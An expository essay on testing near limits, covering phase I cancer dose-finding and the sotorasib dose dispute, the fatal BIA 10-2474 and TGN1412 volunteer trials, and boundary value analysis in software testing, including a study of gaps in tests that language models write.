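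Chen and colleagues also tested a bolder design based on continual reassessment, with the same rules for waiting and for adding patients. They simulated 10,000 trials in each of eight scenarios with five doses. The bolder design overdosed an average of 3.9 more patients per trial than BE-BOIN, about 14 instead of 10 out of roughly 80. It found the MTD in 52.0 percent of trials, compared with BE-BOIN's 55.4 percent, and finished only about a month sooner.

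The bolder design was less accurate in seven of the eight scenarios. In the eighth, the highest available dose was the MTD, and the bolder design identified it in 87 percent of trials, compared with 68 percent for BE-BOIN. No available dose was too high in that scenario, so the design could not overdose patients as it did elsewhere. But doctors cannot know before the trial that the top dose is tolerable.

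Even in the scenario that favoured the bolder design, finding the MTD more often did not lead to a better choice of treatment. The FDA now encourages developers to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm, which can be lower than the MTD. In a second stage of each simulated trial, 40 more patients got either the estimated MTD or the dose below it. The best dose in this scenario was one level below the top, and the bolder design chose it in 67 percent of trials, compared with 71 percent for BE-BOIN.

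## What cancer dose-finding trials have cost and taught

Simulations show how dosing rules compare when their assumptions hold, but we need records of real trials to see how much dose-finding has harmed patients and how much doctors have learned from it. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 465 phase I trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. The trials tested 261 drugs on 13,847 patients.

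### Deaths, side effects and responses

Investigators judged that the treatment possibly, probably or definitely caused the deaths of 93 of the patients (0.7 percent). In total, 1,111 patients (8 percent) died during the trials, most of them for other reasons, as expected among people with advanced cancer. The most common severe side effects were shortages of blood cells. A severe lack of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, affected 16.9 percent of patients, and severe fatigue affected 5.1 percent.

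A *response* means that a patient's tumours shrank by a set amount or disappeared, and a *complete response* means that they disappeared.

| Trials begun in | Patients | Deaths from treatment | Responses | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 5,882 | 0.7% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 2006–12 | 6,220 | 0.6% | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| 2013–19 | 1,745 | 0.7% | 18.0% | 4.3% |

The response rate almost doubled while the death rate stayed the same. The response rates cover only the two thirds of patients whose tumours doctors assessed. Over the whole period, 12.2 percent of these patients responded. If none of the others did, the rate among all patients was 8.2 percent.

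Children's trials had a worse balance of benefit to harm. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* (Waligora, Bala and colleagues, 2018) pooled 170 trials with 4,604 patients and estimated that about 1 child in 10 responded and 1 in 50 died of drug effects, with an average of 1.3 severe side effects per child. The response rate was 28 percent for blood cancers but only 3 percent for solid tumours.

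The estimate of 1 in 50 is uncertain because only 70 of the 170 trials clearly reported whether the drug had killed anyone. Those 70 trials had 37 such deaths among 1,838 patients. If the other 100 trials had none, the rate across all the trials was about 0.8 percent, close to the adult figure. Response rates also depend heavily on which children take part. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* reports a more recent series of 242 courses of treatment, 25 percent of which led to a response.

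Unlike healthy volunteers, cancer patients in these trials have at least some chance of benefit to weigh against the risk. Children cannot legally consent, and Waligora and colleagues note that research rules generally require a prospect of direct benefit for them when the risk is more than slightly above minimal.

### Why the record cannot show the effect of bolder dosing

Neither analysis tested whether doctors can dose more boldly without killing more patients. Chihara and colleagues had no information on how each trial raised its doses, though they report that most used the 3+3 rule. The children's trials differed too little to compare, since 144 of the 170 began with a dose increase of less than 100 percent and only four used dosing that the reviewers classed as aggressive.

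The drugs also changed over the two decades. Naoko Takebe, one of Chihara's co-authors, told Reynolds in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials* that the higher response rate was largely due to newer drugs and combinations. Consistent with this, combinations produced responses in 15.8 percent of patients and single drugs in 3.5 percent. Between the first and last periods, the response rate rose from 3 to 25 percent in kidney cancer and from 7 to 26 percent in melanoma, but it was below 2 percent in pancreatic cancer in both periods. A general change in dosing would not explain such uneven progress.

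Frail patients can die at a dose that most people tolerate, so a death from treatment does not show that the dose was too high. Treatment killed 1.3 percent of patients with low levels of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness, compared with 0.5 percent of other patients. The adult figures leave out most trials that give a new drug to humans for the first time, because drug companies run those trials. The National Cancer Institute more often tests combinations of drugs that doctors have already used separately.

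A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to a bold or a cautious design with the same drug. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 0.7 to 1.05 percent of patients, it would need about 11,000 patients in each group. The median trial in Chihara and colleagues' analysis had 24 patients.

Caution also has a drawback, which is easier to see. In the children's trials that reported these figures, an average of 39 percent of patients got less than the dose the investigators finally recommended, and 32 percent got that dose.

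### The designs that doctors use

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022, counting separate groups of patients within a trial as separate trials. About 74 percent of those that raised doses step by step used the 3+3 rule, down from 88 percent in an earlier review. About 10 percent used model-based designs such as continual reassessment. The paper lists a lack of time, statisticians, funding and published examples among the obstacles to using these designs.

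The choice of rule can change the recommended dose. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* (Zettler, 2024) cites a reanalysis of 22 trials that had used 3+3. Continual reassessment would have recommended the same maximum tolerated dose as 3+3 in 55 percent of them, and a newer method, the Bayesian optimal interval design, in 64 percent. Nobody knows the true maximum for these drugs, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

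In their review, Li and colleagues found that rates of dose-limiting toxicity differed significantly between the designs, but they warn against reading this as a ranking of safety. Continual reassessment usually targets a dose that causes such toxicities in 20 to 30 percent of patients, whereas 3+3 typically selects one that causes them in about one patient in six. A trial with a higher target rate will normally cause more toxicity even if it works as planned.

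About half of the escalation trials never reached a maximum tolerated dose. Investigators in such a trial learn that the highest dose they tried was tolerable over the weeks of observation, but not where the limit lies. They still have to recommend a dose, and choosing the highest one they tried can cause problems, as it did with the lung cancer drug sotorasib.

### Sotorasib

Sotorasib blocks a mutated form of KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers. Researchers had long considered KRAS impossible to target with a drug. *Drugging KRAS* describes the drug's first trial, in which 129 patients took 180, 360, 720 or 960 milligrams a day. No dose caused a dose-limiting toxicity, and the investigators chose the highest for further testing. Of the 59 patients with lung cancer, 32 percent responded.

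According to Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain in *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, the trial was meant to find a dose that would be toxic in 25 to 30 percent of patients, although tumours were already responding at lower doses. The investigators never found that dose, so they chose 960 milligrams without knowing either the highest tolerable dose or the dose above which more of the drug gives no added benefit.

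Drug levels in patients' blood suggested that this second point might be much lower. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* explains that the gut can absorb only a limited amount of sotorasib, and that exposure to the drug was similar at every dose from 180 to 960 milligrams. A patient on the top dose had to swallow eight pills a day.

The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in May 2021 at 960 milligrams, but required its maker, Amgen, to compare that dose with 240 milligrams. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's leading cancer drug regulator, co-wrote an editorial that called Amgen's trials "hampered by a lack of robust dose exploration," as quoted in KFF Health News' *Amgen Plows Ahead With Costly, Highly Toxic Cancer Dosing Despite FDA Challenge*.

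Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues published the comparison in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients* (2024). They randomly assigned 209 patients with advanced lung cancer to one of the two doses. The last two rows of the table come from Strohbehn and colleagues' account of the same trial.

| Outcome | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 104 | 105 |
| Response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
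| Response or stable disease | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Severe side effects of the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Lower dose or interrupted treatment | 39.4% | 22.1% |

### Two readings of the same trial

Amgen argues in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that 960 milligrams has the better balance of benefit and risk, citing the higher response rate, longer survival, and a trial in bowel cancer where the higher dose also did better. Strohbehn and colleagues reply that none of the differences in benefit was statistically significant, while severe side effects were much more common at the higher dose. They think most of the extra drug passes through the gut, causing side effects there without reaching the tumour.

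The trial was too small to settle the question. On the printed figures, the response rate was 8 percentage points higher at the higher dose, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 points in favour of the lower dose to 20 in favour of the higher one. Severe side effects were less common at the lower dose, with an interval for the difference of about 4 to 28 points. The evidence that the higher dose adds harm is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it adds benefit, but a useful benefit remains possible. A trial would need around 500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference in response rates.

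The bowel cancer trial also leaves open whether the higher dose works better. Its 160 patients received either a standard treatment or sotorasib at one of the two doses with a second drug. Compared with the standard treatment, the rate at which patients died or their cancer grew was 51 percent lower with the higher dose and 42 percent lower with the lower dose. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the investigators had not planned to compare the two doses.

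Strohbehn and colleagues go too far when they argue that the higher dose cannot work better because the amount of drug in the blood is the same. Hochmair and colleagues measured about 1.3 times as much exposure at 960 milligrams as at 240. That is a small increase for four times the dose, but it could produce a small benefit. Both sides have conflicts of interest. Amgen employees were among Hochmair's co-authors, and a switch to 240 milligrams would make a month's supply, priced at about $21,000, last four months. Ratain has testified as an expert for makers of generic drugs.

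Combining studies has barely narrowed the uncertainty about whether lower doses of sotorasib work as well as the standard dose, because few patients started on a lower one. In *Standard Versus Reduced Sotorasib Dosing in KRAS G12C-Mutated Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026), Aung and colleagues combined ten studies. The response rate was 33 percent among 1,347 patients who started at 960 milligrams and 26 percent among 130 who started lower. The ratio of the two rates was 1.26, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.83. Aung and colleagues conclude that lower doses may work about as well, but the interval is also consistent with a substantial advantage at the higher dose.

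In December 2023 the FDA declined to grant the drug full approval because of flaws in a separate trial comparing it with chemotherapy. The agency ordered a new trial but left the approved dose at 960 milligrams.

### Project Optimus

The FDA launched *Project Optimus* in 2021 to stop such disputes from arising after approval. The agency says that the method used to choose doses dates from chemotherapy and leaves the doses of newer drugs poorly understood. The agency wants companies to compare several doses, including in randomized trials, as early in development as possible.

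The old approach was common. In Zettler's review of 116 cancer drugs approved between 2010 and August 2021, nearly 40 percent had the maximum tolerated dose as their recommended dose. For about 80 percent of the drugs, companies did no further work on the dose after the phase I escalation. Many doctors had lost confidence in the resulting doses. In a survey of 119 cancer specialists, 87 percent had started patients on less than the recommended dose.

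Correcting a dose after approval is slow and often fails. Pazdur, quoted in The Cancer Letter's *RIP MTD*, called it very difficult to fit a lower dose to a drug once the main study is over. An FDA analysis that Zettler cites found that dosing studies the agency required after approval took a median of six years, and that 11 completed studies led to only five dose changes.

The final guidance, FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), therefore advises companies to identify the best dose before they apply for approval. It does not cover the starting dose in first human trials, cell and gene therapies or cancer vaccines, and it does not specifically address drugs for children. The 2023 draft, as Zettler describes it, recommended that phase I trials identify a range of doses instead of a single one, and that companies then compare at least two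 of them. The comparison did not have to be large enough to prove a difference in benefit or safety. That keeps trials affordable, but a company can follow the advice and still get a result as ambiguous as sotorasib's.

The first assessments of the project's effects are sceptical. Ratain (2025), in *Reducing Drug Toxicity and Costs Through Off-Label Dosing*, maintains that the doses of many approved cancer drugs appear excessive. Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked at how companies chose doses for divarasib and elisrasib, two successors to sotorasib. Divarasib has kept patients alive longer than first-generation KRAS drugs did, but that does not show that its dose is right. Lung cancer patients in its first trial took between 50 and 400 milligrams a day. Tumours shrank even at 50 milligrams, and the published results showed no clear relation between dose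 and response. The company nevertheless chose 400 milligrams for further development, and the publication gave blood measurements for only four patients at that dose.

Strohbehn and colleagues acknowledge that 400 milligrams may turn out to be the best dose, and that both drugs entered human testing before the FDA announced the project, although the companies chose their final doses after the announcement. The two cases suggest that old habits persist in at least part of the industry, but they were reported by long-standing critics of high doses and don't show how typical these companies are.

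### When the limit of tolerability is worth finding

Phase I trials assume that benefits and side effects rise together. This assumption comes from chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells, both cancerous and healthy. If more drug always kills more of the tumour, the best dose is the highest that patients can stand, and finding that limit accurately is worth some risk. But there were exceptions even with chemotherapy. Ratain and Lichter recall in *Empowering the FDA to Require Dose Optimization of All New Oncology Drugs* that the same belief led doctors to give very high doses for breast cancer, a treatment they have since abandoned.

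A targeted drug acts on a particular molecule, and once it has blocked nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose can add little benefit. Suppose a drug's benefit at a dose of d milligrams is d/(d + 50) of its maximum. It delivers 83 percent of the possible benefit at 240 milligrams and 95 percent at 960 milligrams, while its side effects may keep increasing with the dose. The effect of the leukaemia drug ibrutinib appears to level off in this way. Doctors give 420 milligrams a day, but Zettler cites studies in which 140 milligrams blocked more than 95 percent of the target. Further trials are needed to show whether patients do as well on the lower dose.

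For such drugs, the most useful information comes from doses well below the highest tolerable one, so investigators have to measure benefit at several doses as well as count toxicities. In a small trial of the lung cancer drug zorifertinib, 12 of 15 patients responded to 200 milligrams twice a day and 9 of 15 to 300 milligrams. Severe side effects affected 60 percent of the first group and 87 percent of the second. The groups were too small to show that the lower dose worked better, but the results gave the developers a reason to choose it.

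The usual way of counting toxicities also suits chemotherapy better than targeted drugs. Investigators typically count only the toxicities that occur in the first treatment cycle, but patients may take a targeted drug for many months. Diarrhoea that is bearable for a month can make a patient stop taking the drug within a year. A dose can therefore pass phase I and still be too high for long-term use.

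Knowing the maximum tolerated dose can still help, because it sets the upper end of the range worth comparing. But it does not guarantee a good dose, even for a drug that kills cells much as chemotherapy does. In 2021 the FDA approved one such drug, melphalan flufenamide, for multiple myeloma at the maximum tolerated dose found in a 3+3 trial. In a later randomized trial, patients who took it lived a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 months for those on an existing drug. The difference could have been due to chance, but FDA reviewers had also concluded that the dose was too toxic for its benefits to outweigh its risks. The agency withdrew its approval in 2024.

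## The BIA 10-2474 trial in healthy volunteers

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug that killed one healthy volunteer and left four others with neurological symptoms in Rennes, France, in January 2016. The Portuguese company Bial was developing it, mainly for nerve pain, and a French contractor, Biotrial, ran the trial. The volunteers' dose was half the maximum that the French medicines agency, ANSM, had approved, and about ten times the dose that already had nearly the full effect on the drug's target.

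That target is an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Blocking the enzyme raises anandamide levels, which companies hoped would relieve pain. They had worked on more than ten such drugs, but none had reached the market, often because the drug worked poorly.

### The approved range

Nobody had taken the drug before the trial, so the approved range of doses (the certified region) was based on tests on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. In ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), an independent committee of twelve experts calculated that the highest dose without observable harm in animals was equivalent to 96 milligrams in a person. This figure matches the 10 milligrams per kilogram from the three-month rat study, multiplied by a standard conversion factor of 0.16 and a body weight of 60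 kilograms. Bial set the maximum dose at 100 milligrams.

| Part of the trial | Doses (mg) | Dates | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 100 | July–October 2015 | none |
| Single dose, with and without food | 40 | October–November 2015 | none |
| Daily for ten days | 2.5, 5, 10, 20 | October–December 2015 | none |
| Daily for ten days | 50 | from 6 January 2016 | one death, four people ill |
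| Daily for ten days | 100 | never began | – |

Apart from the food test, each dose had its own group of eight volunteers, two of whom took a placebo. In the first group, two people started 24 hours before the rest, but in every later group everyone started together.

Bial's animal results implied that blocking the enzyme completely in humans would take 10 to 40 milligrams. In the volunteers, 0.25 milligrams blocked about half of its activity and 5 milligrams blocked almost all of it, but Bial and Biotrial kept the original maximum dose.

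The trial's organisers chose 50 milligrams a day based on drug levels in the blood. At 10 milligrams a day, the drug had built up to about 1.7 times its level after a single dose. If the same held at 50 milligrams, the volunteers' exposure would resemble that from a single dose of 85 milligrams, and six people had already tolerated a single dose of 100. But the blood results from the 20-milligram group were not yet available, and the protocol did not require the organisers to have them. According to the ANSM committee, exposure began to rise faster than the dose at about 20 milligrams a day, and at 50 milligrams the level was still climbing slightly on the fifth and sixth days. Bial's experts maintained that the data they had were reassuring enough.

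### Five days at 50 milligrams

*Enquete sur des incidents graves*, by the government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), reconstructs what happened next. One volunteer felt unwell on the morning of Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing. His first symptoms were ordinary and seemed to pass. At about 6.30 p.m. other volunteers alerted the staff, and a doctor found alarming signs. Biotrial sent him to Rennes University Hospital, which registered him at 9.28 p.m. Biotrial's letter to the hospital mentioned a possible link with the drug.

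At 8 a.m. on Monday, staff began giving the other seven volunteers their sixth dose without first asking the hospital about the volunteer who had been admitted there. His score on a coma scale that runs from 15 (fully alert) down to 3 fell from 14 at 5.12 a.m. to 8 at 9.56 a.m. Biotrial phoned the hospital at about 9 a.m. and suspended the trial that afternoon. The five of those seven who had taken the drug went into hospital between Wednesday and Friday.

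*Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*) describes three patients with memory problems and severe loss of coordination, one of whom became brain dead. Scans showed damage in the pons, part of the brainstem, and in the hippocampi, which are essential for memory. Four of the six people who took the drug agreed to appear in that report (HealthDay, 2016). The ANSM committee covered all six. Two survivors still had symptoms when they left the hospital in Rennes, two had milder symptoms and no apparent lasting damage, and one had no symptoms.

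The inspectors found three major failings. Biotrial gave the sixth dose without checking the sick man's condition. It did not tell the other volunteers about him or ask whether they still consented. Biotrial and Bial did not inform ANSM until Thursday. Biotrial replied that the hospital should have kept it informed, that there was no significant medical news at 8 a.m., and that no rule required fresh consent after every adverse event. It also accused the inspectors of denying it a fair chance to respond, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported. The sixth dose raised the other volunteers' total from 250 to 300 milligrams, and nobody can tell how much of their illness it caused.

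### What the last increases could teach

Like a targeted cancer drug, BIA 10-2474 could do little more good once it had blocked its target, the enzyme FAAH. The ANSM committee argued that higher doses only made it more likely to bind to something else, and the drug was especially prone to this. It blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, while a similar drug from Pfizer did so at about 14,000 times.

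In a simple model of the two effects, a dose of d milligrams blocks a share d/(d + 0.25) of FAAH, which roughly fits the measurements in the volunteers. For an enzyme that needs 100 times as much of the drug, the share is d/(d + 25).

| Daily dose | Share of FAAH blocked | Share of the other enzyme blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mg | 50% | 1% |
| 5 mg | 95% | 17% |
| 20 mg | 98.8% | 44% |
| 50 mg | 99.5% | 67% |
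| 100 mg | 99.8% | 80% |

Raising the dose from 20 to 50 milligrams adds less than one percentage point to the intended effect and 22 points to the unintended one. The real dose-response curve was steeper than this, and the cause of the injuries is uncertain. The committee could not decide whether they came from the blocking of related enzymes or from direct damage by a fragment of the molecule. A later review, *Beyond Body Weight*, attributes the injuries to effects on other fat-splitting enzymes.

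Bial had reasons for going higher. A first trial in humans is meant to test tolerance, and d'Autume and Duhamel accepted that it was legitimate to look for a safety margin above the effective dose. Neither Bial nor ANSM considered the drug high-risk, so the rules allowed a dose range based on the dose that was harmless in animals instead of the lowest dose likely to have any effect. The committee agreed that 100 milligrams was a logical ceiling when only animal data existed, but called it "absolutely excessive" in light of the human measurements and said Bial and Biotrial should have revised the plan as those came in.

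A trial that stopped at 20 milligrams would have shown that people tolerated four times the fully effective dose for ten days, but not that a dose two and a half times as high could kill. Doctors need to know this because patients sometimes take a double dose by mistake, some people clear a drug slowly, and other medicines can raise its level. Patients with chronic pain would also have taken the drug for much longer than ten days, and the committee thought that the drug had probably built up in the brain. At 5 milligrams a day, a patient would have taken 250 milligrams in total over 50 days. Whether that would have been dangerous depends on how quickly the brain clears the drug, which nobody knows.

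But six people are too few to measure a safety margin. If all six had stayed well at 50 milligrams, the result would have ruled out only risks of injury above about 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A drug that injured one person in ten would leave all six unharmed more than half the time.

Some of the missing information was available without giving anyone a higher dose. Bial had tested the drug on only three of the about 300 enzymes in FAAH's family and a handful outside it, while Janssen had tested its own FAAH drug on 50 enzymes. The committee thought a broad screen of proteins would probably have been useful. It found no warning of brain damage in the animal studies, but *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* cites a later reading of those studies that noted unsteadiness and weakness even below toxic doses.

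Finding a drug's safety margin is also worthwhile only if someone is likely to use the drug. In a test of pain in mice, the highest dose of BIA 10-2474 reduced the animals' reaction by 41 percent, compared with 76 percent for gabapentin, an existing medicine. Bial left the gabapentin result out of its summary for investigators. The committee's chair, Bernard Bégaud, told AFP that drugs tested in trials should at least have some chance of being useful (Medical Xpress, 2016).

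The accident also slowed other research. Regulators halted trials of similar drugs, including one for social anxiety that was on hold from January to December 2016 (*The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*). In August, the FDA concluded that the toxicity was unique to Bial's drug (BioCentury, *FDA*, 2016). Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar injuries.

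### TGN1412, where the first dose did the harm

The Rennes volunteers fell ill near the top of a long series of doses, whereas six healthy men in London became critically ill after the first dose of TGN1412 in March 2006. The German company TeGenero was developing this antibody for leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, and symptoms began within about 90 minutes, too late for the first man's reaction to protect most of the others. The men's immune systems released a flood of signalling molecules, and several of their organs failed. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

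The antibody activates certain immune cells by attaching to a molecule on their surface. Researchers later found that the corresponding cells in the monkeys lacked this molecule, so the animals could not have shown the danger. The entire range of doses certified as safe was wrong, so choosing a dose far below its upper limit gave no protection. A longer wait after the first man's infusion could have spared the other five, but only a much lower starting dose could have spared him. When another company tested the same antibody years later, it began at a thousandth of the London dose. Animal data misled the Rennes team as well, but they had months of human measurements they could use to correct the range.

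### The 2017 rules and the speed of learning

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007, after the London accident. The guideline reserved its strictest advice for high-risk drugs, so Bial could follow the rules and still give 50 milligrams to everyone at once. After the inspection, France's health minister said that ANSM had followed the regulations but that the rules needed strengthening, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The European agency revised its guideline in 2017 to cover later dose groups and repeated dosing. Four of the revised guideline's rules relate directly to what went wrong in Rennes.

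In each group, one volunteer should normally take the drug before the others, alongside one on placebo if the trial uses it. A 24-hour lead adds one day per group. If the man who fell ill first in Rennes had been a day ahead, the others would have had four doses, a total of 200 milligrams, when he went to hospital. The 20-milligram group had taken that amount over ten days without serious harm. A lead of the full ten days would have spared the others entirely, but added ten days to every group.

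Under the 2017 rule for trials in healthy volunteers, dosing should normally stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group. Serious reactions include any that threaten life or require a hospital stay, while severe reactions are those that prevent a person from carrying on normal activities. The Rennes protocol suspended dose increases only if four of the eight volunteers had severe reactions of the same kind, and it had no rule for a serious reaction. The 2017 rule would have required Biotrial to stop on Sunday night. Its drawback is that an unrelated illness can hold up a trial until doctors find the cause.

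Under the guideline, the sponsor must set and justify a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account the dose at which the target is fully blocked. Exceeding that maximum requires a scientific reason and evidence that doing so is acceptably safe. The guideline also describes looking for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers as inappropriate. A maximum can shorten a trial, but it also means that researchers learn less about the safety margin. In Rennes, a ceiling of 10 milligrams would have removed three of the six groups that were due to take the drug daily.

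Before each dose increase, the team must review the safety results, drug levels and effects from earlier groups, and adjust the plan if necessary. The next group therefore has to wait for the laboratory results. The ANSM committee also wanted smaller increases near the top of the range. If each step had raised the dose by a quarter, going from 20 to 49 milligrams would have taken four steps instead of one. The daily-dose groups had started about three weeks apart, so the three extra groups would have added about nine weeks and exposed 18 more people to the drug. However, the gap between the last harmless dose and the first harmful one would probably have been much smaller.

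### Consent without medical benefit

For a cancer patient, even a dose near the limit is an attempt at treatment. The volunteers in Rennes could not benefit medically and were paid for the inconvenience. Only the value of the knowledge to other people could justify the risk to them, and that value fell sharply once the drug fully blocked the enzyme.

The argument that adults may accept danger for money or to help others, as they do in many jobs, depends on their knowing what they are accepting. The ethics committee asked to approve updated information sheets once Bial and Biotrial had chosen the later doses, but d'Autume and Duhamel report that Biotrial declined, citing a very tight schedule. A doctor told volunteers in the daily-dose groups their own dose, but their written information did not include the planned series of doses. Someone deciding whether to take 50 milligrams would have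 had good reason to ask how much effect the drug already had at 5. The consent form also included a promise to tell volunteers any important news that might change their minds, but on the Monday morning they took the sixth dose without hearing how the man in hospital was.

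## Testing software at the boundaries of its inputs

A computer program, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, can fail thousands of times in a test without lasting harm, so testers can try inputs on both sides of a limit. Boundary value analysis, a method from the 1970s, concentrates on these limits. The tester groups the possible inputs into classes, such as valid and invalid dates, so that the program should treat all inputs in a class alike, and then tries inputs on each border between classes, just inside it and just outside it. Programmers often make mistakes at these borders, such as writing "more than 25" when they mean "25 or more". Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report, notes that the DO-178 guidelines for aircraft software call for tests at boundary values.

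### One wrong symbol

Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Suppose a program takes a height in whole centimetres and a weight in whole kilograms. It should return "Underweight" for a BMI below 18.5, "Normal" from 18.5, "Overweight" from 25 and "Obese" from 30. But the programmer typed > instead of ≥ in the comparison with 25, so the program returns "Normal" for a BMI of exactly 25.

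| Weight at 200 cm | BMI | Correct label | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 kg | 24.75 | Normal | Normal |
| 100 kg | 25 | Overweight | Normal |
| 101 kg | 25.25 | Overweight | Overweight |

Each of the three tests detects a different mistake. The test at 99 kilograms would fail if the program's border were too low, and the test at 100 fails here because the border is too high. The test at 101 would fail if the programmer had typed "equal to 25". Three tests at each of the three borders make nine in total.

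A tester who picked inputs at random would need far more tests. If heights run from 100 to 220 centimetres and weights from 20 to 200 kilograms, in whole numbers, there are 21,901 combinations. Only seven of them have a BMI of exactly 25, from 100 centimetres and 25 kilograms up to 220 centimetres and 121 kilograms. The tester would need about 3,100 tests on average to hit one of the seven, and about 9,400 for a 95 percent chance of hitting one. A computer could run every combination in moments, but somebody must also know the right answer to each one to check the results.

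Dividing the inputs into classes does not help much by itself. If the tester picks one overweight person at random, the chance of exposing the fault is about 1 in 230. Even a test at the border can miss the fault. At a height of 175 centimetres, a BMI of 25 corresponds to 76.56 kilograms, and the faulty program labels both 76 and 77 kilograms correctly.

### Faults in an avionics system

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, reported that dividing inputs into classes added little to random testing. Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, compared the methods on real faults in an avionics system of about 20,000 lines of code.

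Reid used the system's problem reports to find faults that tests of single modules could have exposed. For each fault, he worked out every input that would trigger it and every input that each testing method would allow. From the overlap, he calculated the probability that the method would detect the fault, so his results did not depend on which examples a tester chose. In the BMI program, for example, a rule that allowed any height and tested the whole-number weights nearest the border would expose the fault at 7 of the 121 heights, so its probability of detecting the fault would be about 6 percent.

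He published two sets of results. The second leaves out three faults that the developers' own tests should have caught but missed because of wrong values in the test set-up.

| Method | Detection, first analysis | Tests per module | Detection, second analysis | Tests per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis | 79% | 13.6 | 75% | 13.7 |
| One input per class | 33% | 7.6 | 16% | 5.1 |
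| Best method based on the code's structure | – | – | 17% | 4.7 |

In the first analysis, eight random tests per module did as well as testing one input per class, but matching boundary value analysis took about 50,000 random tests. Boundary value analysis used only about twice as many tests as the one-per-class method, so its success came mainly from which inputs it tested.

Reid's faults all came from one system, and the change in the averages after he removed three suggests that he started with only 15 to 20. The developers had already tested every branch of the code, so these were faults that branch testing had missed. Reid did not weight the faults by how dangerous they were, and he found that boundary value analysis would always have missed some of them.

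In later experiments, tests near borders also did better, though by a smaller margin. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) describes a tool that aimed tests at both sides of the comparisons in a program's code and detected 11 percent more faults on average. In another experiment, researchers planted faults and compared several ways of choosing tests. The best put half the tests on the borders and half inside the classes.

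That mixture makes sense because a fault can lie anywhere. If a programmer had left in a special case that mislabelled anyone 163 centimetres tall, the nine border tests at 200 centimetres would all pass. These comparisons also reveal little about unidentified borders, because a tester can only aim tests at a border known from the specification or the code.

### What language models leave untested

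Language models now write many tests, and they seem to have the same difficulty with unstated boundaries. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, prompting each model in four ways. This produced 14,320 sets of tests, and 72 percent of them ran properly and contained a real test.

The models usually covered boundaries that appeared directly in the code, but often left out unusual inputs that the code did not mention. Among the tests that ran, only 35 percent of the relevant cases included a missing value, 39 percent an empty one and 24 percent a negative number. The models covered more than 93 percent of the cases for inputs that can only be true or false. When Shi and colleagues disabled the parts of the functions that handle errors, the tests detected the change only about 10 percent of the time.

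These figures measure which inputs and behaviours the tests checked, not how many real faults they missed. A function may handle a missing value correctly even if nobody tests it. The study also left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The gaps appeared in simple functions too, so complicated code cannot be the only cause.

### Looking for unwritten borders

Boundary value exploration searches for boundaries by running the program instead of reading its specification. Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, introduced the term because specifications are often vague, incomplete or missing. For example, they tested the date library of the programming language Julia, whose latest possible date is given as 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149. When they entered the same day one year later, the library accepted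 it without an error but returned the day as 28 instead of 31. It reported an error when they entered a month or day that was too high.

The search needs a way to recognise a border. The *program derivative* of two inputs, a and b, is the difference between their outputs divided by the difference between the inputs:

program derivative = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b).

Here P(a) is the program's output for input a, and d_out and d_in are measures of distance that the tester chooses. Two inputs that are close together but give very different outputs have a high derivative and probably lie on opposite sides of a border.

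Dobslaw and colleagues' 2022 study used a very simple measure of output distance, the difference in length between the two printed results. "Normal" has six letters and "Overweight" has ten, so the distance between them is 4. For a person 200 centimetres tall, the BMI program then has these derivatives:

| Pair of weights | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 98 and 99 kg | 0 | 0 |
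| 99 and 100 kg | 4 | 0 |
| 100 and 101 kg | 0 | 4 |
| 99 and 101 kg | 2 | 2 |

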